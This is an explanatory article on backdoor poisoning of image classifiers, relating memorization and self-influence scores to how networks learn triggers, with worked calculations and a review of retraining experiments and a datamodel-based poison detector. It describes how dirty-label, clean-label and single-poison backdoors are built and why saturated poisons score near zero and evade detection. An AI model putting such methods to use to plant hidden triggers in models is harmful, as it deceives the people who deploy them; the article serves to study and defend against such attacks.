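# Memorization and self-influence scores of poisoned training samples

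## What memorization and self-influence scores measure

In a backdoor attack, an attacker plants altered samples in a machine-learning model's training set so that the trained model behaves normally except on inputs that carry a pattern the attacker chose. Researchers have developed scores, mostly for other purposes, that measure how much a trained model depends on any one of its training samples. Applying these scores to the planted samples can help show whether a network stores them one by one, as it stores unusual samples, or learns a single rule from them.

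### Backdoors and poisoned samples

Suppose a training set holds 50,000 photographs in ten classes. An attacker picks 500 photographs of trucks, dogs and ships, paints a small red square in the corner of each, and changes their labels to "bird". Someone then trains a network on the whole set. The network does about as well on ordinary photographs as it would have without the tampering, so testing it on clean images does not reveal the attack. But when the attacker adds the red square to new photographs, of trucks for example, the network classifies most of them as "bird". The red square is the *trigger*, "bird" is the *target class*, and the 500 altered photographs are *poisoned samples*, or *poisons*.

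*BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017) introduced the backdoor attack. One of its examples was a street-sign classifier that mistook a stop sign with a yellow Post-it note on it for a speed limit sign. In the paper's scenario, a dishonest contractor ran the whole training process. Later attacks need less access. The attacker only adds samples to the training set, and the victim trains the model.

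The usual measure of a backdoor is its *attack success rate*, the share of triggered test inputs on which the model gives the attacker's output. Turner, Tsipras and Mądry (2019), in *Label-Consistent Backdoor Attacks*, count it over the test images that do not belong to the target class:

$$\text{attack success rate}=\frac{\text{number of test images with } y\neq t \text{ and } f(T(x))=t}{\text{number of test images with } y\neq t}.$$

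Here $x$ is a test image, $y$ is its true label, $T(x)$ is the same image with the trigger added, $f$ is the trained network, and $t$ is the target class. The condition $y\neq t$ excludes images of real birds, because if the network classifies a bird with the trigger as "bird", that is not evidence of a backdoor.

The survey *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* (2025) sorts most attacks into two families by whether the attacker changes the label. In a *dirty-label* poison, the attacker changes the label to the target class, for example by labelling a truck "bird". A *clean-label* poison has a label that still fits its content, such as a picture of a bird with a red square added as the trigger, labelled "bird". Clean-label poisons are harder for a human inspector to spot but also harder to make work, because the network can classify the bird from its shape without using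 the square. Turner and colleagues therefore distort the bird before they add the trigger. One of their methods uses an image generator to move the picture part of the way towards another class. The other adds a small perturbation, computed to raise the loss (the training error) of a separately trained network. A person still sees a bird, but the network can now classify the picture more easily from the trigger than from the bird's shape.

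### The memorization score

Feldman (2019), in *Does Learning Require Memorization?*, gave the first formal definition of what it means for a model to memorize a label. The idea is that the model gets the label right only because that very sample was in the training set. For the $i$-th sample,

$$\mathrm{mem}_i=P\big(h_S(x_i)=y_i\big)-P\big(h_{-i}(x_i)=y_i\big).$$

Here $S$ is the training set, $x_i$ is an input, and $y_i$ is its label in the set, which may be incorrect. $h_S$ is a model trained on all of $S$, and $h_{-i}$ is a model trained the same way without sample $i$. Training is partly random (for example, in the starting weights), so the same data yield slightly different models. Each probability is the share of these models that give $x_i$ the label $y_i$.

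An ordinary photograph of a truck might get the label "truck" from 99% of models trained with it and 97% of models trained without it, giving a score of 0.02. This sample is *typical*, because the model would get it right without training on it. For a truck half hidden in fog, the figures might be 98% and 10%, giving a score of 0.88, and the sample is *atypical*. Feldman counts a label as memorized when the score passes a fixed threshold, such as 0.5.

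Feldman argues that memorizing some training samples can improve test accuracy because real data contains many rare subpopulations. A class such as "bird" mixes a few common subpopulations (species, poses, backgrounds) with many rare ones, and the training set will hold only one example of many of the rare ones. An algorithm cannot tell from one unusual photograph whether it represents a rare subpopulation that will appear again at test time or an outlier that will not. Ignoring all such photographs lowers accuracy on the subpopulations that do recur, so the best test accuracy requires fitting the outliers too, along with some wrong labels. Feldman calculates the effect for 50,000 samples from 50,000 subpopulations whose frequencies follow Zipf's law (the $i$-th most common has a frequency proportional to $1/i$). About 17% of the samples are then the only one from their subpopulation, and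 an algorithm that does not fit them has an error about 7 percentage points above the best possible. Memorizing a wrong label on a common kind of image, however, has no benefit and can do harm, because the rest of the data shows what the label should have been.

Computing the score directly is impractical for most datasets because it requires leaving out each sample in turn and retraining many times, which would take millions of training runs for 50,000 samples. Feldman and Zhang (2020), in *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, used the same set of models to estimate every sample's score. They trained each model on a random 70% of the data, so any given sample was in the training data of about 70% of the models and missing from the rest. The difference between the two groups' accuracy on that sample estimated its score. They trained 4,000 models each for CIFAR-100 (50,000 small pictures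 in 100 classes) and MNIST (handwritten digits), and 2,000 for ImageNet (about 1.28 million photographs in 1,000 classes).

Images with scores near 0 were clear, conventional views of their class, while those near 1 were unusual, highly ambiguous or mislabelled. High scores were common except on MNIST, whose digits vary little. About 32% of ImageNet's training images scored 0.3 or more. When Feldman and Zhang removed these images and retrained, test accuracy fell by about 3.4 percentage points, compared with about 2.6 when they removed the same number at random. The memorized images therefore contributed more to accuracy than average, even though some were mislabelled, probably because most randomly chosen images are easy and the model can do without them.

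A memorized training image often helps mainly on a few similar test images. On CIFAR-100, Feldman and Zhang found 1,015 pairs in which a memorized training image strongly affected accuracy on a particular test image. The pairs involved 888 test images. In most pairs the two images were visibly alike, and some were near duplicates. Training without the memorized images in these pairs lowered accuracy on the 888 test images from 72.1% to 45.4%, which accounted for nearly all of the accuracy lost on the whole test set.

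The score does not distinguish useful rare samples from errors. Li, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail*, criticize work on memorization for routinely conflating valid but rare samples with noise. Usynin, Knolle and Kaissis (2023), in *SoK*, distinguish the two by their effect on other samples, because a rare but valid image helps with at least one test image, while a mislabelled one may help with none.

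Near copies reveal another limit of memorization scores. If two almost identical photographs resemble nothing else in the training set, a model trained without one still learns the label from the other, so the exact score of both is close to 0. (With the 70% subsets, the estimate for both is about 0.3, because the other photograph is missing 30% of the time.) Becker, Konrad and colleagues (2026), in *Random Label Prediction Heads for Studying Memorization in Deep Neural Networks*, use such a pair to argue that Feldman's score measures how well the rest of the data predicts a sample, and that it can miss samples the network has stored. Their own measure gives every training image an additional random label and tests whether an extra output layer can learn to recover it from the network's internal representation. Since a random label is unrelated to the image's content, success means the representation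 has kept something specific to that image. On CIFAR-100, this measure correlated with Feldman's score at only 0.08. A low memorization score is therefore good evidence that a sample is replaceable, but much weaker evidence that the network has kept no trace of it.

*Characterizing Structural Regularities of Labeled Data in Overparameterized Models* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) proposed the *consistency score*, or C-score. It is the probability that a model predicts a sample's label after training on random subsets that exclude the sample, averaged over subsets of different sizes. At any one subset size, this probability matches the left-out probability in Feldman and Zhang's estimate, so for a sample that the model fits when trained on it, the memorization score is roughly one minus the consistency score.

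### Leave-one-out effects and self-influence

A training sample's *leave-one-out effect* on a model output, such as the loss on a particular test image, is how much that output changes when the model is retrained without the sample. The memorization score is the special case where the output is accuracy on the removed sample itself. Removing a whole set of samples at once, such as all the poisons, gives a *group effect*, which can be far larger than the sum of the leave-one-out effects. With the twin photographs above, removing either one changes almost nothing, but removing both changes the prediction.

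Because retraining takes so much computation, much of the literature estimates these effects from gradients. The estimated effect of a sample on the model's loss is called *self-influence* when the loss is measured on that same sample and *cross-influence* when it is measured on a different one. Usynin and colleagues define memorization as self-influence, but their definition refers to retraining, which the gradient estimates only approximate.

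Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, brought the older of the two main estimates into deep learning from robust statistics. Instead of deleting a sample, they calculate what would happen if its weight in the training loss changed by a tiny amount, and then extrapolate to a weight of zero. For a sample's effect on itself the result is

$$I_{\text{self}}(z)=\nabla_\theta L(z,\hat\theta)^{\top}\,H_{\hat\theta}^{-1}\,\nabla_\theta L(z,\hat\theta).$$

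$z$ is the sample with its label, $\hat\theta$ stands for the parameters of the trained model, and $L(z,\hat\theta)$ is the model's loss on $z$. The gradient $\nabla_\theta L$ is a list of numbers, one per parameter, that gives the rate at which the loss on $z$ changes as each parameter changes; $\top$ turns this column of numbers into a row so that the product comes out as a single number. $H_{\hat\theta}$ is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the average training loss, and $H_{\hat\theta}^{-1}$ is its inverse. Divided by the number of training samples, $I_{\text{self}}(z)$ approximates the rise in the loss on $z$ if $z$ were missing from training. (Koh and Liang's own expression has a minus sign, since it describes adding weight to the sample.)

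The gradient is large when the model fits the sample badly. The inverse Hessian accounts for the other samples. If a parameter change that lowers the loss on $z$ would raise the loss on many others, those samples limit how far the parameters move, and the self-influence of $z$ is small. The sample $z$ can move the parameters a long way when the change barely raises the loss on the others.

The derivation assumes that training has reached the minimum of a strictly convex loss, which deep networks do not satisfy. Practitioners therefore replace the Hessian with a better-behaved matrix, often the Gauss-Newton matrix $G$, and add a damping term $\lambda I$, where $I$ is the identity matrix and $\lambda$ is a small positive number. Koh and Liang got a correlation of 0.86 between predicted and actual changes in loss, but on a convolutional network with only 2,616 parameters. Zhu and Cangelosi (2025),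 in *Revisiting Data Attribution for Influence Functions*, attribute the gap between influence estimates and true leave-one-out retraining to the non-convex loss, the random starting weights and the course of the optimization. Usynin and colleagues note that agreement seems to get worse as networks get larger and deeper, and they recommend retraining when there is enough compute. Self-influence has an additional problem, because the gradient on a sample is close to zero once the network fits it almost perfectly. A damped estimate at the final parameters can therefore be small even for a sample that the network memorized.

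Pruthi, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent*, avoid the Hessian altogether. Their method, TracIn, follows the training run and credits each sample with the reduction in loss that occurs when the algorithm uses it. A single gradient step on sample $z$ moves the parameters against the gradient of its loss, and to a first approximation this lowers the loss on another sample $z'$ by the step size times the dot product of the two gradients. When $z'$ is $z$ itself, the dot product is the squared length of the gradient, and the sum over training becomes

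$$\mathrm{TracIn}_{\text{self}}(z)=\sum_{i=1}^{k}\eta_i\,\lVert\nabla_w \ell(w_{t_i},z)\rVert^2.$$

Here $w_{t_1},\dots,w_{t_k}$ are $k$ checkpoints, copies of the parameters saved at training steps $t_1$ to $t_k$; $\eta_i$ is the step size around the $i$-th checkpoint; $\ell$ is the loss; and the double bars denote the length of the gradient. The sum is never negative. It is large for samples whose gradients are large or stay large for much of training, so Pruthi and colleagues could test whether it ranks mislabelled images first.

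Influence functions and TracIn treat near copies of a sample differently. An influence function approximates the effect of removing one sample, which may be zero if near copies remain in the training set. TracIn scores each copy by the training steps taken on that copy. A sample with a hundred near copies can therefore have a leave-one-out effect of zero and still have a positive TracIn score, although the copies lower that score by helping the network fit the sample sooner, so that its gradient is large for less time.

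Researchers commonly use two shortcuts to reduce computation. The first is to compute gradients for the last layer only, but a result from Feldman and Zhang counts against this, at least for memorization. When they kept the lower layers of a network trained on all of CIFAR-100 and retrained only the last layer on random subsets, the number of images with memorization scores above 0.25 fell from 18,099 to 38, because most of the memorization had already happened in the lower layers. The second shortcut is to use a substitute for the memorization score. *Unveiling Privacy, Memorization, and Input Curvature Links* (Ravikumar, Soufleri and colleagues, 2024) studies how sharply the loss curves as the input changes. Measuring this curvature takes one trained network instead of thousands, and it tends to be high for the same rare and difficult images that have high memorization scores.

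### Exceptions or a rule

Jiang and colleagues illustrate the difference between rules and exceptions with English verbs. A learner has to memorize *go–went* and *eat–ate* separately because they can't be inferred from other verbs. *Kiss–kissed* and *kick–kicked* follow a rule, and a learner who knows it can form the past tense of a verb they have never heard before.

A network could learn a backdoor as a set of exceptions or as a rule. On the *exception account*, it memorizes each poisoned sample separately, such as a truck with a red square labeled "bird" and a ship with the same square and label. On the *rule account*, it learns one shared link from the red square to "bird", and each poison is another instance of that link. A trigger that works on new images is consistent with both accounts, because memorized samples also affect predictions on similar inputs, as the CIFAR-100 image pairs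 show. The scores test the accounts more directly, because they depend on whether the remaining data, including the other poisons, can make up for the loss of any one poison.

Some verbs fall in between. *Sing–sang* and *ring–rang* break the general rule but share a small pattern. A learner could pick up that pattern from a few examples or memorize each verb separately. A backdoor planted with only a few poisoned samples may be closer to these verbs than to either extreme.

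## What each account of backdoor learning predicts for the scores

A poisoned sample's memorization score depends on how many other poisons carry the same trigger. The same image can look like a memorized exception when it is the only poison and typical when the attacker has added fifty more like it. Two short calculations with invented numbers show why.

### The score as a function of the number of poisons

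Let $g(k)$ be the chance that a model trained on the clean data plus $k$ poisons gives the attacker's output on a triggered image it has not seen. If the attacker plants $p$ poisons, $g(p)$ is the expected attack success rate.

Now take one of the $p$ poisons, a truck with a red square and the label "bird". Models that train on this picture almost always fit it, so the first probability in its memorization score is close to 1. Models that train without it have still seen the other $p-1$ poisons, and the missing truck is then just another new image with a red square. They label it "bird" with probability $g(p-1)$, so

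$$\mathrm{mem}_i\approx 1-g(p-1).$$

Suppose that $g(0)=0.02$, $g(5)=0.30$ and $g(50)=0.97$. Then a lone poison has a score of 0.98, one of a group of six has a score of 0.70, and one of a group of 51 has a score of 0.03. The picture, trigger and label are the same in all three cases, but the picture is atypical in the first case and typical in the last.

The same curve shows how removing poisons affects the attack. Removing one poison lowers the success rate by $g(p)-g(p-1)$, and removing all of them lowers it by $g(p)-g(0)$, the group effect. With the invented values, going from 5 poisons to 50 raises the success rate by 0.67, or about 0.015 per added poison, while removing all 50 lowers it by 0.95. The attack is at *saturation* where the curve has flattened near its top, so that adding or removing one poison changes nothing. In the experiments of *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* (2023), a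 model's output on triggered images rises with the number of poisons in its training set, so an increasing $g$ is a reasonable assumption.

*When Does Data Value Reduce to Class Balance?* (Bai and Zhi, 2026) analyses an extreme case in which the training set consists of groups of interchangeable samples, and a model needs only one sample from a group to handle all inputs of that kind. If a group has two or more members, each has a leave-one-out value of exactly zero, although removing the whole group reduces performance by a fixed amount. If networks learned a trigger this way, $g$ would jump from its lowest to its highest value at $k=1$, and two poisoned samples would both score zero.

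The formula $1-g(p-1)$ assumes that the network fits the poison. If only 60% of training runs fit it, the score is $0.60-g(p-1)$. The formula also assumes that the poison resembles the triggered images on which $g$ is measured, which is true of most dirty-label poisons but not of clean-label ones. A model that was never trained on a red square may still label a bird with a red square "bird". If it does so 95% of the time, even a lone clean-label poison scores at most 0.05. Turner and colleagues add distortions that make the bird in such pictures harder to recognize, which should raise the score.

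Estimating the score from random subsets shifts it too. When Feldman and Zhang train on 70% of the data, a model trained without one of the 51 poisons also lacks about 15 of the others, leaving about 35. The estimate is then close to $1-g(35)$, somewhat above the exact score. With subsets of 10%, only about five other poisons remain, and the estimate rises to roughly 0.70. This may explain evidence, cited in the survey *Training Data Influence Analysis and Estimation* (2022), that small training subsets sometimes expose poisons better than large ones. For such cases, the survey recommends the Shapley value, which averages a sample's effect over training sets of every size, including those too small for saturation. In Bai and Zhi's model, the Shapley value of each member of a group is an equal share of the group's value, while the leave-one-out value is zero for each of them.

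### What the two accounts imply for the curve

Under a strict version of the exception account, training on the other poisons does not help the model predict the label of the one left out. $g$ therefore stays near its lowest value, and every poison scores close to 1 however many there are. But then the trigger would not work on new images either, so the attack would fail.

The exception account works only if memorized samples can affect predictions on similar inputs. Feldman calls this *coupling*, meaning that a model's prediction on one sample correlates with its predictions on others from the same subpopulation. For example, a network that has memorized a foggy ship with a red square as "bird" may give the same label to another foggy ship with a red square, but not to a dog with one. This account predicts that $g$ rises slowly as the poisons cover more kinds of image, and at different rates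 for ships and dogs. The rule account predicts that the trigger starts to work on ships and dogs at about the same number of poisons, because the poisons all teach the same link.

The average score at a single number of poisons is not enough to distinguish these accounts. If a saturated backdoor succeeds on 97% of new images, its poisons must have an average memorization score of about 0.03, regardless of the network's internal mechanism. Better evidence comes from how $g$ grows with the number of poisons and from which poisons' scores differ from the average.

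### The same effect in ridge regression

Ridge regression, a linear model with a penalty on large weights, allows an exact calculation. It chooses the weights $w$ that minimize

$$\sum_i (y_i-w^{\top}x_i)^2+\lambda\lVert w\rVert^2,$$

where $x_i$ is an input, $y_i$ is its label (here a number) and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. Suppose that $p$ of the inputs contain a trigger of size $a$, in a direction orthogonal to everything else in the data, and that their labels ask for one extra unit of output. The calculation sets aside the rest of each image, which is accurate if the contents of the poisoned images roughly cancel out. The solution is then

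$$\text{leverage of each poison}=\frac{a^2}{\lambda+pa^2},\qquad \text{response to the trigger}=\frac{pa^2}{\lambda+pa^2}.$$

A sample's *leverage* is how far the model's output on that sample moves when its own label moves by one unit, so it plays the part of self-influence here. The response is how much the trigger adds to the output on a new input. For illustration, take $a=3$ and $\lambda=1$:

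| Poisons ($p$) | Leverage of each poison | Response to the trigger | Response after removing one poison | Response after removing all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 0.099 | 0.989 | 0.988 | 0 |
| 500 | 0.002 | 0.9998 | 0.9998 | 0 |

Every poison adds $a^2$ to the denominator, so each one's leverage shrinks roughly in proportion to $1/p$. Because the poisons all share one direction, their leverages add up to the response, which never exceeds 1.

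To represent the exception account in this model, we replace the shared trigger with a private pattern for each of the 500 poisons, orthogonal to all the others. Each poison then has a leverage of $a^2/(\lambda+a^2)=0.90$, no matter how many there are. This is about 450 times its leverage with the shared trigger. A new input with a different pattern gets no response.

Granziol and Flynn (2025), in *A Linear Approach to Data Poisoning*, work out a more realistic version, in which the clean inputs are random and also vary along the trigger direction. Half the samples have the label $-1$ and half $+1$. The attacker adds a trigger of size $\alpha$ to some of the $-1$ samples, which make up a share $\theta$ of the whole training set, and changes their labels to $+1$. For a vanishing penalty and more samples than features, the trigger's average effect on the output is

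$$\mu_0=\frac{2\alpha^2\theta}{1+\alpha^2\theta}.$$

As before, the effect rises steeply and then levels off. With $\alpha=10$, poisoning 1% of the data gives an effect of 1.0 and poisoning 10% gives 1.8, out of a maximum of 2. Granziol and Flynn saw a similar pattern in an image classifier trained on ImageNet. Their formula depends on the poisons' share of the data, while the simpler one depends on the number of poisons. The share matters if clean inputs also vary along the trigger direction, because they pull the weight in that direction back towards zero. More poisons are then needed for the same effect as the amount of clean data grows.

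Statisticians call the pattern in the table *masking*, in which one outlier hides the effect of another. *Approximations to worst-case data dropping* (2024) traces warnings about it back to 1974. Masking also makes it hard to estimate a group's effect by adding up the effects of its individual samples. *On the Accuracy of Influence Functions for Measuring Group Effects* (Koh, Ang et al., 2019) derives a correction for removing several identical copies of a training sample. Applied to the ridge example, the correction implies that the influence-function estimates for the ten poisons add up to only 1/91 of their true group effect. For 500 poisons, the fraction is 1/4,501.

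On real datasets, the estimates were more accurate than in this worst case. Koh and colleagues trained logistic regression models, removed groups of 0.25% to 25% of the data, and compared the predicted effects with the actual ones. The estimates were usually too small, but they ranked the groups almost correctly, with rank correlations of 0.89 to 0.99. For copies of a sample, their correction is largest when few other samples remain in the direction of the removed ones, as happens when every poison is removed and no sample with the trigger is left.

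The case in the first row of the table, $p=1$, has also been studied. *Provable one-poison backdoor attacks on linear models and ReLU neural networks* (Peinemann, Arnold and colleagues, 2025) proves that a single poison can be enough. The attacker picks a random direction, which in a high-dimensional space is almost orthogonal to the clean data, and makes the poison very large in that direction. The poison then dominates training until the model fits it. At test time the attacker adds a multiple of the poison to an input. With high probability, this makes a linear classifier predict the target class for every clean input. The attacker needs to know the size of the training set, the training method and bounds on the inputs and outputs, but none of the individual samples.

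When the training set contains only one poison, removing it removes the backdoor, so its leave-one-out effect equals the group effect. The model has still learned a general rule about one direction. A large effect from a single sample is therefore weak evidence for the exception account when there are very few poisons.

### Memorization capacity

*Excess Capacity and Backdoor Poisoning* (Manoj and Blum, 2021) uses "memorization" in a different sense. It explains when a backdoor is possible at all in terms of *memorization capacity*, which measures how much room a class of models has for extra behaviour on inputs that never occur in ordinary data.

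Their setting has two labels, a true labelling function $h^*$, a distribution $\mathcal{D}$ of ordinary inputs, and a class $\mathcal{H}$ of functions from which the learner chooses. The class can memorize the disjoint sets of inputs $X_1,\dots,X_k$ on top of $h^*$ if, for every choice of one label $b_i$ per set, it contains a function $\hat h$ with

$$\hat h(x)=b_i \text{ for all } x\in X_i,\qquad \Pr_{x\sim\mathcal{D}}\big[\hat h(x)=h^*(x)\big]=1.$$

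The memorization capacity is the largest such $k$. For a backdoor, each set must consist of the triggered versions of all inputs whose true label differs from the target, for example every non-bird with a red square. A capacity of at least 1 means that some function in the class can give the whole set a single label and still label ordinary inputs correctly, which is much closer to learning a rule than to storing exceptions.

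Manoj and Blum prove that a backdoor attack can succeed if and only if this capacity is nonzero. If it is at least 1, there is a trigger for which a number of poisons on the order of

$$\frac{\mathrm{VC}(\mathcal{H})+\log(1/\delta)}{\varepsilon}$$

is enough. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the trained model then gives the attacker's output on at least a share $1-\varepsilon$ of the triggered inputs. $\mathrm{VC}(\mathcal{H})$ is the VC dimension, the largest number of points that the class can label in every possible way. The required number does not grow with the amount of clean data. If the capacity is zero, no attack meets the definition of success.

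The theorems apply only if the function class contains the true labelling function, each label covers at least 2% of inputs, and the trigger never changes an input's true label. The learner must also pick a function with the fewest training errors, and after a successful attack, that function must fit the clean and poisoned samples perfectly.

Linear classifiers can have positive or zero capacity, depending on the clean data. If the inputs have $d$ dimensions but the clean data occupy only an $s$-dimensional subspace, the capacity is at least $d-s$, and an attacker can plant that many backdoors at once, each with its own trigger. For example, if images have 784 pixels and the clean ones span 600 dimensions, an attacker can plant 184 backdoors. But if the clean data fill a convex region in every dimension, the capacity of linear classifiers through the origin is zero, because any change to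 the classifier would alter its predictions on clean inputs.

Manoj and Blum's memorization capacity does not determine the memorization score of a particular sample. Its definition involves the function class, the data distribution and the available triggers, but not the number of poisons. A capacity of 1 is compatible with a score of 0.98 for a lone poison and with a score of 0.03 for one of 51 poisons. Manoj and Blum distinguish their notion from the memorization of training data that Feldman and Zhang study.

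The proof does imply that poisons have low memorization scores when there are enough of them for the theorem to guarantee a backdoor through "memorization capacity". Some function fits all the clean and poisoned samples, so the learner finds such a function. By a standard generalization bound, a function that fits enough randomly drawn triggered inputs also gives the label the attacker wants on nearly all the others. In the notation above, $g$ is at least about $1-\varepsilon-\delta$ at that number of poisons. If the attacker adds one more, its memorization score is at most about $\varepsilon+\delta$, or 0.06 for $\varepsilon=0.05$ and $\delta=0.01$.

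However, the guarantee is loose. A linear classifier on 784 pixels has a VC dimension of 785, so the guarantee requires roughly 16,000 poisons, multiplied by an unspecified constant factor. Peinemann and colleagues point out that the requirement can be very large when the attacker wants a small error. With fewer poisons, the theorem does not determine $g$ and therefore does not predict the scores.

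### Self-influence against the group effect

A single score can mislead, so it helps to compare self-influence with the group effect, measured here as the fall in attack success rate after removing all the poisoned samples and retraining.

| | Group effect high | Group effect low |
|---|---|---|
| Self-influence high | Fits the exception account if it persists with many poisons. With only one or a few, the rule account fits as well. | Fits the exception account. The model has memorized the poisons, but the trigger does not work on new images. |
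| Self-influence low | Fits the rule account, in saturation. | Settles nothing. |

With many poisons, a fixed trigger should rarely produce the top-left cell. High memorization scores mean that $g(p-1)$ is low, and adding one more poison would have to make the attack work. This combination is more plausible if each poison has its own trigger, or if the attacker tests the backdoor only on images close to particular poisons.

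A model can also show the pattern in the bottom-left cell when it has stored near copies of a sample. In *Counterfactual Influence as a Distributional Quantity*, Meeus, Shilov and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned 1,000 copies of a small language model, GPT-Neo 1.3B, on random halves of a set of questions and answers. Some answers appeared once. Others appeared in five versions, four of them with one word or word fragment replaced at random. Self-influence averaged 1.410 for the unique records and 0.495 for those with near copies. Yet the models had retained more of the answers with near copies. When given the questions, they generated text much closer to the stored answers for these records, with an average BLEU score, which measures overlap with the original text, of 0.363 against 0.070 for the unique records.

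Backdoor poisons are usually different pictures that share only the trigger and the label. If their self-influence is low and their group effect is high, the model relies on what they share, as the rule account predicts. The model may still have stored details of the individual pictures without the backdoor depending on those details.

Cross-influence can help tell a saturated sample from an unimportant one. Meeus and colleagues found that, for the unique records, the most influential training sample had on average 9.1 times the influence of the runner-up. For records with near copies, the ratio was only 1.3, because the copies had almost as much influence on a record as the record itself. Saturated poisons should likewise influence one another about as much as they influence themselves.

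Low values on both measures can have several causes. The model may have failed to fit the poisons, or they may be clean-label samples that it would have classified correctly anyway. A gradient-based estimate of self-influence can also be small because the network fits the sample well. The group effect may be too low because some poisons stayed in the training set. With the invented values above, removing 50 of the 100 poisons still leaves a backdoor that works 97% of the time.

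## Experiments that retrain with and without poisoned samples

Researchers can trace the curve $g$ by training many networks on random subsets of a poisoned dataset and comparing those that received more poisons with those that received fewer. *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* (Khaddaj et al.) trained 100,000 networks this way for each of eight attacks. *Measuring the Effect of Training Data on Deep Learning Predictions* (Lin, Zhang et al., 2022) trained fewer networks but studied much smaller attacks, one with only 20 poisons among about 50,000 images.

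### How the output on one poison depends on the others

Khaddaj and colleagues trained ResNet-9 networks, small image classifiers that take about 40 seconds to train, each on a random half of CIFAR-10 (50,000 small pictures in ten classes). For every image, they recorded the *margin*, which is the network's raw score for the image's label minus its highest raw score for any other class. The margin is positive when the network predicts the image's label, so a truck with a red square and the label "bird" has a positive margin when the network classifies it as a bird.

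They define a *feature* as any yes-or-no property of an image, such as whether it contains the trigger. The feature's *output function* is

$$g_\phi(k)=\mathbb{E}_{z}\Big[\,\mathbb{E}_{S'}\big[f(z;S')\;\big|\;S'\text{ contains }k\text{ samples with }\phi,\; z\notin S'\big]\Big],$$

and its *strength* is the change from one more sample,

$$s_\phi(k)=g_\phi(k+1)-g_\phi(k).$$

Here $\phi$ is the feature, $z$ is a random training sample that has it, $S'$ is a random subset of the training set, and $f(z;S')$ is the margin on $z$ of a network trained on $S'$. Because $z\notin S'$, the network is evaluated on a poison it never trained on, so $g_\phi$ measures what the other poisons contribute. It corresponds to the left-out probability in the memorization score, but uses margins instead of probabilities.

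To illustrate the definitions, Khaddaj and colleagues put a red square on a random 1% of the images and changed their labels to a single class. The margin on held-out poisoned images rose steadily with the number of poisoned images in the training subset, while the margin on clean images stayed flat. The margin on held-out poisoned images would not rise if the model memorized each poisoned image strictly as a separate exception.

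However, the experiment covers only a narrow range of poison counts, because a random half of a dataset with 500 poisons almost always contains between 215 and 285 of them. It therefore does not measure the effect of the first few poisons, where the two accounts differ most. A margin can also keep rising once the network gives the attacker's label, so a positive strength does not mean that one more poison changes any prediction.

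Strength at small $k$ does not distinguish between the two accounts. In an example from Khaddaj and colleagues, adding one picture of a rare dog breed quickly improves accuracy on that breed, while adding one picture with grass in it changes little. The rare breed is a strong feature by their definition, but its pictures are also the kind of sample that Feldman expects a network to memorize.

### Datamodels and a saturated attack

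To estimate strength for many features at once, Khaddaj and colleagues used a method from Ilyas, Park and colleagues (2022), in *Datamodels*. A *datamodel* predicts a network's output on one chosen image from nothing but the list of samples in its training set. The version that Ilyas and colleagues used is linear:

$$f(z;S')\approx \theta_0+\sum_{i\in S'}w_{z,i}.$$

The weight $w_{z,i}$ estimates how much including sample $i$ raises the margin on image $z$, and $\theta_0$ is a constant. Ilyas and colleagues trained 300,000 networks on random halves of CIFAR-10 and fitted the weights by regression, with a penalty that pushes most of them to zero. The fitted predictions had a correlation above 0.99 with the networks' actual average outputs. For half of the test images, removing fewer than 200 well-chosen training images was enough to cause a misclassification, so ordinary predictions can also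 depend on a small group of samples.

When $z$ is a training image, Ilyas and colleagues fit its datamodel only to networks trained without $z$. The weights therefore measure the influence of other training images on the model's output for $z$, not the self-influence of $z$.

Khaddaj and colleagues prove that, if the datamodels are accurate, the strength of a feature is approximately

$$\frac{1}{p}\sum_{z\in\Phi}\left(\frac{1}{p}\sum_{i\in\Phi}w_{z,i}-\frac{1}{n-p}\sum_{i\notin\Phi}w_{z,i}\right),$$

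where $\Phi$ is the set of $p$ training samples with the feature and $n$ is the size of the whole training set. For each poison, the bracket is the average weight of the poisons minus the average weight of the clean samples. The subtraction is necessary because a subset of fixed size that gains a poison loses a clean sample.

The method assumes that the trigger is stronger than any other feature that the same number of samples share. Khaddaj and colleagues tested this on eight attacks. Four used dirty-label poisons, with two triggers at two doses, 1.5% and 5% of the training set. The other four used clean-label poisons, two with Turner and colleagues' adversarial perturbation and two without it. Some of the triggers were a fixed black pattern in the top left corner. Others had three parts, with one part in each poisoned sample and all three in each triggered test image.

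Using the true list of poisons, they computed the bracketed difference for every training image and measured how well it ranked poisons above clean images. The AUROC was at least 97.0% in seven of the settings, but only 60.9% in the second setting, a dirty-label attack with 5% poisons.

The cause was saturation. This training set contained 2,500 poisons, so a random half had about 1,250, enough that a few more or fewer no longer changed the output on held-out poisons. When Khaddaj and colleagues then trained on random 30% subsets, with about 750 poisons each, the output again depended on the number of poisons, and the AUROC rose to 99.34%. Both measurements used the same poisoned images, and the attack success rate after training on the full dataset was 96%. A poison can therefore score close to zero even when the attack is highly effective.

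The fourth setting had the same share of dirty-label poisons but a different trigger. Its success rate was higher, at 99%, but subsets of 50% still gave an AUROC of 97.7%. The number of poisons at which the margin stops rising therefore depends on the trigger, and a high success rate is not enough to tell whether an attack has passed that number.

In support of the assumption, Khaddaj and colleagues argue only that the strength must be large at some number of poisons, because the output must be low with none of them and high with all of them. But their method requires the strength to be large at the number of poisons in a typical subset, and in the second setting it was not.

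### Finding the poisons by their effects on one another

A defender does not know which samples are poisoned, so the detector in *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* looks for a group of samples that strongly raise one another's margins.

The defender trains the 100,000 networks and fits a datamodel for each of the 50,000 training images. The datamodels' weights form a square matrix with one row and one column per image. If the trigger is strong, the entries that link one poison to another are large, so the poisons' rows and columns form a submatrix with a large sum. After a correction to the diagonal, the $p$ images that maximize the strength formula are the ones whose submatrix has the largest sum. Khaddaj and colleagues prove that these images are exactly the poisons if the trigger is sufficiently stronger than every rival feature and the datamodels are sufficiently accurate.

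In practice the defender does not know $p$, and the search problem is NP-hard. Even a simplified version took a commercial solver several days. Khaddaj and colleagues therefore use a local search. It starts with a random group of images and repeatedly swaps the member and non-member whose exchange raises the sum most, until no swap helps. They run it from 1,000 random starting groups for each of ten group sizes, which double from 10 to 5,120. An image's score counts the final groups that contain it, with each group weighted by one over its size. They then remove the 10% of images with the highest scores (20% in the second setting) and retrain.

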